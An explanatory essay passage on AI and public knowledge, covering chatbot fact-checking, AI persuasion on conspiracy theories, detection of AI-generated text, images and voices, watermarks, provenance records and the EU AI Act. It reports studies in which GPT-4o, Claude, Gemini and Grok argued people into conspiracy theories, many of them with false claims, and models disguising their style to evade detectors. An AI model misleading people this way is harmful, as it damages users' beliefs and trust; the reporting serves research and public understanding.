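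Grok does much less to help people judge an argument for themselves. It named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. In another 59.8% it mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and in the rest it gave a verdict with no evidence. Without a named source or link, readers have to trust Grok much as they would have had to trust the post.

### Learning about politics from chatbots and search engines

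*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots make people's beliefs more accurate. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK rated how strongly they believed true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

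Doing research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and which tool they used made almost no difference. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the others. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two American experiments comparing ChatGPT with Google.

An AI built to inform people may do it better than a general one. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that could draw on the official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums, and gave others the guide in its usual digital form. Those with the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. The second result is encouraging because people who know the limits of their knowledge have more reason to check a claim.

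In a further experiment, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter people's existing views, and neither instruction changed what people learned. This may be consistent with the large persuasive effects in other studies, because the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and shifts towards the truth and away from it may have cancelled out in the average. The study also used models without web search, and today's search engines often put an AI summary above the results, so chatbots and search engines may no longer be so different.

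### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers describe a conspiracy theory and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which could answer each person's particular reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%, enough to take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts were nearly useless against conspiracy theories, because people believe such theories to satisfy psychological needs. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was too general.

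*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and colleagues had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results in the same direction and of similar size, which the journal was still evaluating when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The finding will probably hold up, though the exact numbers may change.

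The same researchers had warned that the technique could also spread conspiracy theories, as MIT Sloan reports. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true.

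| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

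The changes are in points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting a conspiracy theory and at debunking one, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. The newer models moved people further in both directions. Their results come from a later experiment with different participants, so the comparison across generations is loose, but it is what we would expect if the power to inform and to mislead were growing together.

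GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that later experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories. Although it was told to raise belief in them, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Companies can evidently make a capable model hard to use for promoting such theories, but three of the four hadn't done so.

GPT-4o is also the clearest case of accuracy without any benefit to the user. Its false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% when the researchers told it to be truthful, so it could already distinguish many of the true claims from the false ones. It had simply been using that ability to serve its instructions. (Training a model to persuade can lower its accuracy too, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025.)

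### Whether truth has an advantage

One hopeful argument is that better AI persuaders on both sides of a debate would leave people with more accurate beliefs. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, and strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. Finding and writing up evidence used to take time, which often favoured whoever had the most money or the fewest scruples. With AI it takes almost no time, so the quality of the evidence would matter most, and that favours the truth.

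Better evidence helps only if it looks better to the audience, and a liar can invent evidence that looks excellent. In the first two GPT-4o experiments, people said the chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory told them more that was new to them, and they rated its arguments as stronger. Similarly, in the contests between AI and expert persuaders, people felt they learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

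Truth did better when GPT-4o was told to be truthful, with the model debunking theories more than twice as effectively as it promoted them. Part of the gap arose because the model sometimes stopped promoting a theory and argued against it instead. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which GPT-4o would have argued either side, debunking led by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 6.1. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it offers only modest support for the idea that better evidence is more persuasive by itself.

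Even accurate claims can mislead. In the conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points when it argued for a theory. A chatbot could lead someone to the wrong conclusion by truthfully mentioning that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and that officials have refused to release certain files, and a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors.

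Two other results are more favourable to truth. The safeguard-free GPT-4o moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also much more careful about what they would say in public. After a debunking conversation with one of the four newer models, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After talking to Claude or Grok in favour of a theory, it rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. Nobody actually published the posts, but if the result holds on real platforms, false beliefs may spread less easily than they form. People may hold back because sharing something false is embarrassing, which would limit the spread of lies without anyone having to detect them.

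Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told people it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. These were ideal conditions, because the correction came immediately and covered every false claim, whereas a campaign that lies to people doesn't correct itself afterward.

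### Who gains when both improve

A persuader goes looking for an audience, whereas a checker usually waits for someone to ask. This matters more as both get better:

People still misled = people reached × share misled × (1 − share who check × share of checks that work)

Suppose a false story reaches a million people and misleads 10% of them. One in ten checks it with an AI, which puts 60% of them right:

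1,000,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.60) = 94,000

A new generation of models then makes the story twice as convincing and raises the checker's success rate to 90%:

1,000,000 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) = 182,000

Although the checker improved a great deal, nearly twice as many people are wrong. About 59% of people would have to check to bring that number back down to 94,000. The real figure could be worse, because people who check a story may be the ones least likely to fall for it.

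Few people seem to use chatbots regularly to inform themselves or check claims. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a poll of 1,892 registered American voters, 15% planned to ask chatbots for political information. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of the Grok users in its sample on X used it only once, that only 17.8% of requests asked Grok to verify something, and that Grok's replies usually reached small audiences. As Astral Codex Ten complains, people who build or invest in AI still post false claims that they could have corrected by quickly asking a chatbot.

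In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever way the chatbot argued, so the honesty of an AI fact-checker matters most for them. Frequent users changed their beliefs less, perhaps because they had learned when to doubt a chatbot or because they were more sceptical from the start. People who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. A better Grok would therefore mostly help Republicans, and Democrats might dismiss its verdicts.

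People with money at stake are getting the earliest gains from AI forecasting. A founder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and that small investors without expensive tools may soon be unable to profit on prediction markets. Forecasts could still become cheap enough for everyone to use. Astral Codex Ten's test forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of skilled humans would need weeks and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

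Search engines could offer corrections unprompted, as MIT Sloan suggests for searches about conspiracy theories. That would reach people who would never consult a fact-checker, and it could change the calculation above more than a better model would. It would also let the company that runs the search engine persuade people through a tool most of them already use, and the GPT-4o experiments show how little it takes to make an informative AI mislead people.

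## Why signs of AI-generated text, images and voices stop working

Someone who sees a suspicious picture online is more likely to look for a giveaway in it, such as a hand with six fingers, than to ask a chatbot about it. Such a giveaway is a cue, a visible or audible feature that people use to judge whether AI made the content.

A sign is useful only while it is much more common in AI-generated content than in human work. Suppose the word "delve" appears in 40% of chatbots' essays and 2% of pupils' essays. It is then 20 times as common in the chatbots' essays, so a teacher who sees it has good reason to be suspicious. If the figures change to 10% and 5%, it is only twice as common, and a teacher who still relies on it will accuse many honest pupils.

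Cues can stop working in three ways. Developers may fix the flaw in the next model. Users may remove it by editing a text or generating ten pictures and keeping the one with normal hands. People may also pick up the habit from AI, so that it appears in human work too. Publicising a cue helps people spot fakes for a while, but it also shows developers and cheats what to remove.

Some checks don't depend on finding a flaw in the fake. If a caller sounds like a woman's son and asks her for money, she can hang up and ring his usual number, which works equally well whether the voice is robotic or a perfect clone.

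### Telling discernment from suspicion

The share of fakes that people catch can't show how well they tell fakes from real material, since someone who calls everything fake will catch them all. Researchers therefore measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they also call fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two:

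d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell fakes from real material at all.

Suppose a group of viewers catches 80% of fake videos and wrongly flags 20% of genuine ones. A new generator then makes videos without the flaws they relied on, and they catch 55% of fakes and wrongly flag 45% of genuine videos. After a television programme warns them that fakes are everywhere, they catch 75% of fakes but wrongly flag 67% of genuine videos.

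Good cues: 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68
Expired cues: 0.13 − (−0.13) ≈ 0.25
After the warning: 0.67 − 0.44 ≈ 0.23

The warning makes viewers more suspicious but no better at telling fake videos from genuine ones. The share of fakes they catch rises by 20 points, which makes the warning seem to work if that is all we count, but they now also doubt two-thirds of genuine videos.

### Favourite words and punctuation

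Even before ChatGPT, people relied on poor cues to identify AI text. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) showed 4,600 people personal profiles like those on job, dating and holiday-rental sites, some written by language models that predate ChatGPT. People judged who had written them correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. They took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although the models used them too. The researchers used these beliefs to produce AI profiles that people judged human more often than profiles written by humans.

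ChatGPT gave readers better cues, because from late 2022 millions of people were reading one model's prose. The best known cue was "delve", which spread quickly through scientific abstracts in 2023. By the spring of 2024, people were pointing it out in public. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that it soon became less common in papers, while "significant", another word ChatGPT used often, kept spreading. Authors may have deleted "delve" or newer models may have used it less, and word counts can't show which. Authors probably left "significant" in because few readers find it odd.

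People also started using "delve" more in speech. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that it and several other words ChatGPT uses often became more common in academic talks on YouTube after the chatbot's release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with ChatGPT, but either way the word is now a weaker sign of AI-generated text.

By 2025 many readers treated em dashes as a sign that ChatGPT had written a text, which annoyed writers who had always used them. That November Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally avoid em dashes when users told it to. People hiding their use of ChatGPT could then remove the sign with one instruction, but readers could still wrongly suspect writers who used em dashes themselves.

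Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list, *Signs of AI writing*, to help them find chatbot text in articles. It includes habits of style, such as exaggerating a subject's importance, and mechanical traces, such as web links tagged as coming from ChatGPT. The volunteers warn that people write in some of these ways too. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, an add-on with instructions for Anthropic's Claude to avoid the patterns on the list. The mechanical traces don't depend on how well a model writes, but anyone who knows about them can delete them in seconds.

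### Readers who still recognise AI text

Some people are still very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine readers to judge articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models had written the other half to the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones. The five who often used chatbots for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 4.0%. Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all without feedback, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

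The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, but people make more. The experienced readers knew which words AI overuses, and they noticed formulaic structures, vaguely optimistic endings and quoted speakers who "note" and "explain" rather than "say".

Relying on one kind of cue was risky even for the experienced readers. One of them paid a lot of attention to vocabulary and caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tends to use different words, this reader caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles. Another relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author and caught only 16.7% of articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers had o1-pro disguise its style, that reader caught none, while the other four still caught at least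 86.7% each.

These five readers show what is possible, but not what a typical frequent user can do, because Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The models also date from 2024, and a whole article gives readers more evidence than a chat does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation. Frequent users probably keep their advantage because they read new models' prose and update the cues they look for, so they may lose it if they stop.

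### Blinking, hands and shadows

Deepfakes are videos in which AI has generated or replaced someone's face or voice. In June 2018 Siwei Lyu and colleagues at the University at Albany reported that people in deepfakes hardly ever blinked. The software learned faces from photographs, and few published photographs show people with their eyes shut. Within weeks strangers were emailing the team links to deepfakes in which people blinked more normally.

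Extra fingers remained a useful sign of AI-generated images for somewhat longer. Image generators often drew them in 2022, but Midjourney drew hands much better from its fifth version, released in March 2023. Errors in shadows and reflections have no such clear end date, because a generator may make them in one picture and not in the next. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 course that still taught people to look for these errors, along with odd hands, garbled lettering and plastic-looking skin.

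The output of today's generators is hard but not impossible for people to detect. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half were real, and the rest came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. People classified 62.5% correctly, with a signal-detection sensitivity of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer. This implies that they caught about 62% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged about 36% of the real ones. On average they had expected to get 62% right, close to their actual score, but they overestimated how they compared with other people.

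Whether viewers recognize a video as AI-generated can depend as much on how it was made as on what it shows. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers caught 79% of clips in which AI had animated a still picture, but only 43% of clips that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook 36% of real footage for AI. The study used only six clips of each type, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed these figures a lot. Designers had made several versions of each clip and kept the best, as anyone trying to deceive people would.

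Tests of whether people can recognize AI-generated still pictures have produced very different results. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people judged a mix of real portraits and ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. The average score was 85.2%, and people who looked at texture or noticed a painted appearance did better. But two-thirds of the portraits in the collection were AI-generated, so calling everything AI would have scored about 67% if each person saw a similar mix. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% on a set of deliberately difficult pictures, half of them from Midjourney. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Casual fakes may be more like the portraits, while fakes made by a careful deceiver may be more like Pavão's pictures.

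### Cloned voices

Early synthetic voices were easy to recognise by their robotic tone, unnatural rhythm and awkward joins between sounds, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). By 2024 anyone could clone a voice with ElevenLabs, a service that cost as little as $5 a month. That January, a political consultant used an ElevenLabs clone of Joe Biden's voice in calls telling Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

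Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's tools to clone 220 people. Of 300 listeners who judged whether single clips were real, the average listener caught 60.8% of the clones and wrongly flagged 32.6% of the real voices. A separate group heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one was real and the other was that person's clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. This is the more worrying result for phone fraud, because a victim usually wonders who is calling, not whether the caller is a machine. (The researchers hadn't told this group that any voices were AI-generated.)

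Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). In October 2024, 50 people correctly identified 42% of ElevenLabs clones as AI-generated and mistook 38% of human voices for AI. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful cues and made the real speakers sound less human.

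Another 50 people heard the same human recordings mixed with AI voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular and were easier to spot. This group mistook only 19% of the human voices for AI, half as many as the group that heard clones. Good fakes seem to have made people doubt real voices they would otherwise have accepted.

The best evidence on change over time comes from an online game in which people judge whether a voice clip is real. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 1,768 recent players with 472 players from 2021. Recent players caught about the same share of fakes (71.2%, down from 72.9%) but wrongly flagged more of the real clips (35.9%, up from 27.3%).

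| Study | People | AI material | Fakes caught | Real material flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 4 | GPT-4o articles | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 |
| Russell and colleagues, frequent users | 5 | GPT-4o articles | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.20 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney clips | about 62% | about 36% | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Veo 3 clips from text | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
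| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 472 | 13 voice systems | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | 138 voice systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |

Most of the d′ values come from applying the formula to average rates, which can give a slightly different result from averaging each person's d′.

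Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes and have only become more sceptical. The d′ values suggest that players became both more sceptical and less able to tell fakes from real speech. If they had kept their sensitivity of 1.21 and only become more sceptical, they would have caught about 80% of fakes in 2026, not 71%. Their added scepticism may have hidden how much the fakes had improved. Players caught only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to use.

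The comparison is imperfect because the two games used different clips, and both presented a fake more often if it had fooled other players. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. Still, the fall in sensitivity fits the studies of clones, and fraud calls may be even harder to detect. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged scam recordings and got an average of 6 out of 16 right, fewer than expected from guessing.

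### Whether training helps, and for how long

In one of the more successful attempts at training, described by Kamali and colleagues, an expert spent half an hour showing 32 American intelligence analysts 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts recognized more of the real photographs as real. Accuracy on those photographs rose by 14.2 points, though with so few analysts the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 27.7 points.

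Other courses have mostly made people more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, the trained group scored 2.79 points higher than the untrained one, but the training seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier course that improved detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but reduced accuracy on real ones by 5, and a study in which a written checklist without examples made no significant difference.

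Training for voices looks less promising. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but didn't help them identify it. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, then levelled off. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people who were good at detecting fake faces weren't necessarily good at detecting fake voices, so people would probably also need separate training for each medium.

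There is little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts straight after the lesson. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites a course whose effect lasted at least 20 days. Even people who remember a lesson will lose the benefit once new generators stop making the mistakes it covered. People had years to learn to discount advertisers' tactics, but a course about AI's flaws may be out of date within months.

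### The liar's dividend

Doubting real material also does harm. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit dishonest people get when everyone knows convincing fakes exist. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and some people will believe them. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's arrival at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real and appeared in other photographs and videos.

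*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation gained support if people had read about the scandal, but not if they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, so false denials of real videos may work better now.

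A high false-alarm rate does the most damage when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and viewers have the rates implied by Xue and colleagues' results:

Fakes caught: 100 × 0.62 = 62
Real videos doubted: 9,900 × 0.36 = 3,564

When people doubt a video, it is real more than 98% of the time. They might become less suspicious if they knew that fakes were rare, but constant warnings about deepfakes probably make them more suspicious.

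When viewers doubt genuine recordings, unknown people may suffer most. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study with only about two dozen participants, viewers rejected about 28% of genuine clips of unfamiliar people and 10% of genuine clips of familiar ones. Poor picture quality also makes people doubtful. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues added a ghostly double image to a real educational video, without using AI, and viewers found its content less credible. Viewers may doubt a bystander's blurry film of police violence for both reasons.

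### Automatic detectors

Detection software can use statistical patterns that people don't notice. Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. But these patterns stop working for the same reasons as the signs people notice. Russell and colleagues found that two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, each caught every ordinary GPT-4o article in their test. When o1-pro disguised its style, GPTZero caught 46.7% of the articles and Binoculars caught 6.7%. Pangram, a commercial detector, still caught 90%, but it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human articles in that batch.

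Detectors for images and voices have similar trouble with new generators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, found that existing detectors did worse on pictures from two recent models, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Compressing or cropping a picture, as social media sites often do, can also make them fail. Müller and Choong's own voice detector was 94.5% accurate overall, far better than their players, but only 83.7% accurate on one newer family of voice models. In *Is this real?*, detection software did better than people on deepfake images but worse on deepfake videos.

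A detector's false alarms can fall mostly on one group. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-generated. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their words more predictable.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds on purpose, so it needn't disappear when the model improves. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and makes the model favour green ones. Ordinary writing would contain about 50% green words. Suppose a watermarked text of 200 words contains 140 of them:

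Expected by chance: 200 × 0.5 = 100
Standard deviation: √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1
Score: (140 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 5.7

A score of 5.7 almost never occurs by chance. If someone rewrites half of the words, the count falls to about 120 and the score to 2.8, which about one in 400 human-written texts would reach by chance. A university that checked 40,000 essays at that threshold would accuse around 100 honest students. Short texts are also hard to classify because chance has more influence on a small sample.

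Watermarks for images and video hide a signal in the pixels. Google adds one called SynthID to Veo 3's videos. Heavy editing can weaken these signals, and someone who works out how to copy a watermark could discredit a genuine video by adding the watermark to it. The biggest weakness is that watermarking depends on developers' cooperation, which some governments now require. Anyone running an openly available model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person made the content.

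### Provenance records

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was altered. Many camera makers and software companies follow a standard called C2PA, which works roughly like this:

1. The camera calculates a short code, called a hash, from the picture. Changing even one pixel changes the hash.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signed record to the file.
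3. Editing software adds each change to the record and signs it again.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures.

The record lets an honest photographer prove that a picture is genuine, so it counters the liar's dividend better than a tool that only detects fakes. A faker without the key can't produce a valid signature, however realistic AI images become.

But the records are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry them, and many websites delete them when somebody uploads a picture. Most genuine pictures have never had one, so a missing record is little evidence that a picture is fake. A picture with a valid signature can still mislead, because someone can photograph a screen that displays a fake, or post an old photograph with a false caption. The equipment can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user found a way to make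 one of its cameras sign an image that wasn't authentic.

### Outside evidence and calling back

Another approach is to check what the content claims rather than how it looks. *EviScene* (2026) describes a system that compares the scene in an image with outside records, such as an exhibition's schedule or a museum's opening date. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to true and false images, was about 77%, even though some of the pictures came from very recent generators. Such a system can't do much with a picture of a private event that nobody else recorded.

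Checking a scene in person is more reliable than looking for signs of AI in a picture, but it is slower. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, an AI-generated picture showed a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. The inspection would have shown that the bridge was intact however realistic the picture was, but the faker still caused a lot of disruption with very little effort.

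For phone calls, the equivalent is to hang up and ring back on a number from an old bill or address book, never one the caller supplies. A company can make this a rule for large payments. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Ringing the finance director's usual number might have prevented the payment.

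Calling back can still fail if a criminal has taken over the real number, or if the real person doesn't answer while the caller insists that the money is urgent. People can ask a personal question instead. In 2024, a Ferrari executive asked a caller with the chief executive's voice to name a book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller couldn't. This is weaker protection, because an AI that can search someone's emails and posts may find the answer. Neither method helps much with public figures. The voters who heard the fake Biden had no number for him, though they could have called their local election office.

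## Laws written around one generation of AI

A legal definition, like a cue for spotting fakes, can go out of date because people write it to fit the AI they know. This is part of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules made for it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argue that science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2018), thinks "there has always been a pacing problem" but worries that it is getting worse.

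The European Union's AI Act came into force 39 months after it was proposed. In that time OpenAI released GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a different difficulty. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have kept cars out of its centre quite easily in 1900, but nobody yet knew what traffic would do to it. By 1960 the harm was well known, but so many people drove to work that keeping cars out had become difficult.

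Passing laws overnight would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still have to choose between acting early, when they know little about a technology's effects, and acting late, when they face opposition. AI makes late changes easier in one way, since OpenAI can change a chatbot for all its users at once, which nobody can do with a road network. However, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. AI also makes it harder to know the effects in time, because each new model may have some that nobody has studied.

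### Four kinds of mismatch

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses separates four problems that new technology can cause for the law. People often say only that the law has "fallen behind", without saying what is wrong with it.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A gap, where no rule covers new conduct | A law against sharing intimate photographs that doesn't cover fake ones |
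| Uncertain scope | Whether a 1991 law on calls that use an "artificial" voice applies to a clone of a real person's voice |
| A rule that covers too much or too little | Texas's 2019 law against election deepfakes, which covers video and so would miss a fake phone call |
| An obsolete rule | Britain's 1865 rule that someone must walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, which still applied when the first petrol cars arrived |

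When it is unclear whether a law covers a newer kind of AI, a court or regulator can settle the question with one decision. If the law doesn't cover it, usually only a legislature can fill the gap.

Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, adds that technology can change the cost of breaking a rule or enforcing it. A law against impersonating a candidate on the phone also covers voice clones, but an impersonator who needed a gifted mimic when the law was written now needs only a few dollars and a recording. Enforcing the law might therefore require more police staff rather than a new law.

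### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Its drafters knew that AI would change. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies". Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the proposal defined AI with a list of techniques that the Commission could update.

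The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act allowed its list of AI techniques to be updated, but ChatGPT exposed gaps in other parts of the proposal. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. ChatGPT has no single intended use, since it can screen applicants, write poems and draft campaign speeches. The proposal also required people to disclose deepfakes in images, audio and video, but this rule didn't cover text, which is what ChatGPT produced.

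Parliament and the EU's member states spent much of 2022 and 2023 adding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They also replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on what AI systems do. In July 2026 they amended the Act again through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the main dates after that change:

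| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose, mark and label AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August 2026; bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
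| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The delay also covers AI systems intended to influence how people vote, which Parliament had added to the list of high-risk uses. When France elects a president in April 2027, a campaign will be able to run a persuasive chatbot without meeting those duties. A general assistant that favours one candidate may escape them even after 2027, because it wasn't intended to influence votes.

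The Omnibus also has a transitional rule that fits fast-changing AI poorly. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. That makes sense for a lift or a scanner, which may stay the same for 15 years, but it gives the company behind a chatbot a reason to keep an old model it would otherwise have replaced.

The bans on sexual images show that the EU can act faster. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Omnibus didn't contain them. Around New Year, Grok users flooded X with sexualised pictures of real women, and by July the bans were law. Most people could see the harm and few were willing to defend it, as with radio interference in the 1920s. Harm from political persuasion is harder to see, and politicians may disagree about whether it is harm at all.

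### A small model below the threshold

The Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring these duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

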